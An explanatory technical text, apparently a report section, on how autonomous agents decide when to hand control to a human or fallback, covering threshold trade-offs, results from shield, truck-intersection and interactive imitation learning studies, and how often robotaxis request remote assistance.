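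The best threshold depends on the loss from a violation, L, and the loss from a handover, c. With L = 1,000 and c = 5, as in the earlier example, preventing one violation is worth up to 200 handovers. The designer should keep tightening the threshold until preventing one more violation would take more than 200 additional handovers.

Comparing two triggers at one threshold each can mislead. If one hands over in 2% of steps and has violations in 1% of episodes, while the other hands over in 5% of steps and has violations in 0.5% of episodes, neither is clearly better. The designer has to adjust the thresholds so that both triggers have the same handover rate before comparing their violation rates.

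A badly chosen threshold can cause both more interventions and more safety violations than a well-chosen one. Shi and colleagues tested their shield on eight simulated control systems, including a quadcopter and several pole balancers, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps on each. Without the shield, an average of 79 runs per system broke a safety limit. With an optimised threshold, none did, and the shield intervened 313 times per 1,000 runs. With random thresholds, it intervened 642 times, yet 117 runs broke a limit. Some of those interventions probably caused violations themselves, because thresholds that were merely too lenient would not have led to more violations than having no shield.

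### Measures of lost autonomy

A designer can measure the share of steps under the fallback, the share of episodes with a handover, the number of handovers, the human's time or the time the task takes. These measures can rank two rules differently. Suppose that, over ten episodes of 1,000 steps each, one rule hands over once in every episode for 10 steps, and another hands over only once in total, for 500 steps. The first rule interrupts a person ten times but takes up only 1% of the steps, while the second interrupts once but takes up 5%.

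Task time can rise sharply even when handovers are rare. Shi and colleagues' shield intervened 313 times in five million steps, or in about 0.006% of steps if each intervention replaced a single command. But the systems took an average of 23.6 steps to reach a steady state with the shield, compared with 13.3 without it. Most of each run comes after the system has settled, which may be why the handover rate looks small.

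The human's share of the work also depends on how many agents one person supervises. In Hoque and colleagues' user study, each participant supervised three robots for 350 steps. With ThriftyDAgger, participants performed 179 actions on average, or 17% of the robots' 1,050 combined steps but 51% of the participant's time. The robots spent another 7% of their steps waiting because the participant was busy with a different robot.

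If a person has to watch the agent continuously, supervision takes all of their time, even if they rarely step in. A low handover rate is then a poor measure of human effort.

### A truck at a blocked intersection

Hoel and colleagues measured the trade-off in task time. A simulated 12-metre truck starts 200 m from an intersection, with a target speed of 15 m/s, and must give way to crossing cars that it can't always see. The agent chooses once a second whether to go, keep its speed or stop at the line. Its reward is 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision or for passing too close to another vehicle. An episode ends when the truck crosses or collides, or after 100 seconds.

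When the variance trigger goes off, the backup policy stops the truck at the line if braking at 3 m/s² can still stop it there. Otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead. At 15 m/s the truck needs 37.5 m to stop, so a trigger any closer to the line than that has no effect. Hoel and colleagues chose this design because a backup that always braked could leave the truck stopped in the middle of the intersection.

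They trained each type of agent five times, with different random seeds, for three million steps, then tested each trained agent on the same 1,000 episodes. The table shows the average results for a single network in dense traffic, where a new car appears every two seconds on average. The limit σ_a is the highest standard deviation of returns at which the agent keeps control. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the extra driving time per additional collision avoided, compared with the row above.

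| Limit σ_a | Collisions | Mean crossing time | Extra time per collision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 33.0 s | |
| 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s | 1 minute |
| 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s | 25 minutes |
| 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s | 3 hours |

The last limit adds far more time per collision prevented than the first ones do. Going from no limit to a limit of 3 prevents 12 collisions per 1,000 crossings and adds 1.7 seconds to each crossing. Going from 2 to 1 prevents only two more collisions per 1,000 crossings and adds 22 seconds to each. The 1-minute figure is uncertain because the times in the first two rows differ by less than the variation between training runs.

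The truck in the last row may still have some risk of collision. If an agent has no collisions in 1,000 episodes, its true collision rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Testing five agents on the same 1,000 episodes gives less information than testing them on 5,000 different ones.

The crossing time also understates how much the strictest limit hinders the trucks, because it is the mean length of an episode and a truck that never crosses counts as only 100 seconds. A mean of 61 seconds could come from 60% of trucks crossing in 35 seconds and 40% never crossing.

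The results report time, and the handover rate can't be calculated from it. A single stop might keep the truck waiting for two seconds or 20, and sometimes the agent would have stopped anyway, so the handover makes no difference.

The collision rates are also too high for real traffic. Cars in this simulator normally brake if the truck fails to give way, but Hoel and colleagues made them ignore the truck to cause more collisions and make the differences between methods clearer. If real drivers avoided nine out of ten of these collisions, each limit would prevent a tenth as many, and the extra time per collision prevented would be ten times as long.

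### Training for caution instead

Hoel and colleagues also trained agents to maximise CVaR, with no backup policy. In dense traffic, collisions fell to 0.6% at α = 0.5, 0.4% at α = 0.25 and 0.2% at α = 0.1, with crossing times of 37.0, 40.6 and 45.0 seconds. The variance trigger also reached 0.2%, with a crossing time of 39.2 seconds, almost 6 seconds faster than the α = 0.1 agent. But the CVaR agents had no backup policy, and nobody tested a CVaR trigger on the same truck, so these results don't show that variance is a better measure of risk than CVaR.

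The trigger needs a backup policy, but CVaR training has to start from scratch for each new α. Training one single-network agent took 24 hours on a desktop computer.

CVaR training prevented nearly all collisions at a second intersection with sparse traffic and a more restricted view. The agent that maximised the mean drove through at full speed unless it saw a car, and it collided in 10.8% of episodes. The agent trained with α = 0.5 approached slowly enough to stop if a car appeared. It collided in 0.1% of episodes, but the mean crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds, which is about 77 seconds of extra crossing time per collision avoided. Hoel and colleagues report no results for the variance trigger at this intersection.

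### Adding a limit on epistemic uncertainty

The full method, Ensemble Quantile Networks, uses ten networks. Without a limit, it collided in 0.9% of the dense-traffic episodes and took 32.0 seconds to cross. Setting σ_a to 1.5 reduced the collision rate to 0.3% but raised the crossing time to 47.2 seconds. Tightening σ_a to 1 removed the remaining collisions but raised the crossing time to 71.1 seconds.

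Keeping σ_a at 1.5 and adding a limit of 1 on the disagreement among the networks also brought collisions to 0.0%, with a time of 48.9 seconds. The extra limit added 1.7 seconds, while the stricter variance limit added 23.9. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks still disagree about them. A limit on disagreement can stop the truck in those situations without stopping it whenever the return is merely variable.

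Limits on disagreement can also delay trucks in unfamiliar traffic. Another test used an ensemble that estimated only mean returns, with cars travelling at up to 25 m/s, although no car in training had exceeded 15 m/s. Collisions rose with the cars' speed when there was no limit on disagreement. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, but more trucks ran out of time before crossing. Waiting is reasonable in traffic unlike that seen in training, but someone still has to decide when a truck that waits indefinitely can go.

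### When danger is rare, most handovers are unnecessary

Even an accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms if dangerous steps are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 steps are dangerous, and the trigger catches 90% of them but also goes off on 1% of safe steps. It catches 9 dangerous steps and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of handovers are warranted.

The next table shows the effect of moving this trigger's threshold, assuming its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in safe and dangerous steps. The net saving is based on a 20% chance that a dangerous step leads to a violation costing 1,000, a fallback that always prevents the violation, and a cost of 5 per handover.

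| Safe steps with a false alarm | Dangerous steps caught | Handovers per 10,000 steps | Handovers that are warranted | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 509 | 2% | −600 |
| 1% | 90% | 109 | 8% | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 17 | 41% | 1,310 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 6 | 82% | 880 |

The threshold with the highest share of warranted handovers misses more than half of the dangerous steps, so it isn't the best one. A rule under which 8% of handovers are warranted saves almost as much as one under which 41% are. False handovers are worth tolerating if they do little harm and violations are very harmful.

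If the trigger stays the same, making the agent safer lowers the percentage of handovers that are warranted. When training reduces the number of dangerous steps from ten to one, the system still hands over about 101 times, and fewer than 1% of those handovers are warranted. The handover rate hardly changes because almost all handovers are false alarms. To give the improved agent more autonomy, the designer has to raise the threshold or improve the trigger.

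In real systems, dangerous steps and false alarms also come in clusters. Ten dangerous steps may all belong to one skid, and a hundred false alarms may come from one long stretch of wet road. A person may therefore have to take over far fewer times than there are steps above the threshold.

Shi and colleagues call an intervention unnecessary if no violation would have happened without it. They judge an intervention by its outcome, which is also how flags were judged in the sepsis study. The share of necessary interventions was, on average, 10.2% higher with their shield than with an earlier one.

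### What frequent requests do to people

The net savings in the table hold only if people respond to the hundredth request as reliably as to the first. If people ignored a fifth of the requests when 8% are warranted, the saving in the second row would fall from 1,260 to about 1,000. The third row would then be clearly better, as long as people still answered its rarer requests. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may not respond to requests they take for false alarms, which suggests this concern is realistic.

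Frequent requests can also disrupt people who answer all of them. Participants in Hoque and colleagues' user study with the memory card game also used SafeDAgger, which returns control to the robot more readily than LazyDAgger does.

| Average per participant | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 22.1 | 10.0 |
| Human actions | 234 | 220 |
| Robot tasks completed | 3.0 | 5.1 |
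| Pairs of cards found | 17.7 | 20.9 |

The participants did almost the same amount of work for the robots with both systems, but SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often. They also reported more frustration and mental load with SafeDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to the frequent switching.

The difference in the card game is small compared with the variation between participants. The study also didn't separate warranted requests from unwarranted ones, so it measures the effect of interruptions but not whether false alarms make people respond more slowly or stop responding.

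### Learning when a human would step in

A better trigger can reduce harm without using more of the human's time. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a critic to predict when a human supervisor would step in. As in ThriftyDAgger, the agent learns by imitating an expert, not from rewards.

The expert first watches the agent for two episodes and corrects it when necessary. The critic then learns a score for each state and action from these corrections. Its target is −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the agent's action if the two differ by more than a set amount. Training also passes scores back from later states to earlier ones, as in an ordinary critic, so that the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake.

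The agent asks for help when its proposed action scores above the 95th percentile of scores over the states it has visited. The expert keeps control until the agent's proposed action is close enough to the expert's own. The score predicts disagreement with an expert, so it is not a violation probability or a CVaR.

The threshold for requests is a percentile of the agent's scores, so it falls as the agent improves and its scores fall. Lower scores therefore may not make requests rarer, although Cai and colleagues expect them to. The expert's share of the work can still shrink if new states score lower than earlier ones, or if the agent agrees with the expert sooner and gets control back faster.

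In a simplified driving test, the agent asked for less help over time. After 2,000 training steps it asked only near traffic cones and a roadblock, and after 4,000 it no longer asked. ThriftyDAgger's agent still asked near the cones after 4,000 steps.

The main test used a driving simulator with 50 maps for training and 50 others for testing. A trained neural network served as the expert, and each method could use 2,000 expert steps, including steps when the expert only watched. The table shows how each method used those steps and how often the trained agent then reached its destination without help.

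| Method | Who decides when the expert acts | Steps taken by the expert | Expert's share of all steps | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert, who watches throughout | 900 | 45% | 61% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Expert, who watches throughout | 400 | 19% | 62% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Agent, from uncertainty | 2,000 | 55% | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent, from novelty and risk | 2,000 | 21% | 58% |
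| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | Agent, from predicted disagreement | 1,900 | 24% | 82% |

In this task, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism did not have a lower handover rate than ThriftyDAgger, but its agent learned much more from the same amount of help and came close to the expert's success rate of 84%. In a second task, where the agent had to find its way through a series of rooms, the expert took 9% of the steps with the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism and 27% with ThriftyDAgger. The trained agents succeeded in 63% and 42% of attempts, respectively.

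In the driving test in Proxy Value Propagation, the expert took only 400 steps, fewer than with any other method, but had to watch all 2,000. Counting only the steps taken makes the method look the least demanding, even though it used about as much of the expert's time as the others.

Cai and colleagues define safety-critical states as those where the expert brakes suddenly or turns sharply. In these states, their agent learned to match the expert faster than agents trained with the two triggers based on uncertainty or novelty. Its safety cost in the driving test was also lower for the same amount of expert time. Looking ahead seems to matter, because success fell from 82% to 57% without the part of training that passes scores back to earlier states.

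These experiments used a simulated expert instead of people. In the first two episodes, the expert stepped in whenever the two actions differed by more than a set amount, the same rule the critic learns to predict. Human supervisors may be less consistent.

A large difference in actions is also not always dangerous. Hoque and colleagues point out that a robot can move its gripper through empty space in many acceptable ways, but has little room for error when it grasps an object. A trigger based on disagreement might therefore cause too many handovers while the gripper moves through empty space and too few while it grasps.

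### How often robotaxis ask for help

Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who help vehicles in difficult situations, but they do not publish how often this happens. As part of an investigation, US Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In one, quoted in the replies his office published, he asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip and the proportion that changed how the vehicle drove. That proportion would give some idea of how many requests were useful.

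All the companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to Markey's report, which Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator How Often a Human* quotes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey then urged federal safety officials to investigate.

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). The vehicles drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

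These figures give only a loose upper limit on the amount of help, because they don't show how much of the time the staff are busy. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. If they were always busy and each request took 30 seconds, they could handle about 3.5 requests per ride. If they spent 99% of their time waiting, they would handle about one request every 28 rides.

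The software keeps control during most of these requests, so they are not strictly handovers. Waymo's software starts each request and can reject the advice it gets, according to a company post quoted in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. Only a special US team for crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Aurora told the senator that its remote staff can't drive its trucks either, and that a truck follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely.

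Public descriptions of the trigger are vague. Senator Markey's office describes remote staff as stepping in when a vehicle meets an "uncertain or dangerous" situation. That description doesn't specify a risk estimate or a threshold, so it is unclear whether any of these companies uses violation probability, CVaR, disagreement among networks or a fixed list of situations.

An average rate would not be enough to judge such a system, because many vehicles can need help at once. During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's vehicles sent a "concentrated spike" of requests about intersections with dead traffic lights, according to a company post quoted in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*. The vehicles can cross such intersections on their own but sometimes check with a person first. The requests piled up, and waiting vehicles blocked traffic.

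If 70 people each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 vehicles send requests at the same moment, the last one waits about seven minutes. A threshold that works when requests are rare can cause harm during such a surge, because each extra request makes other vehicles wait longer.
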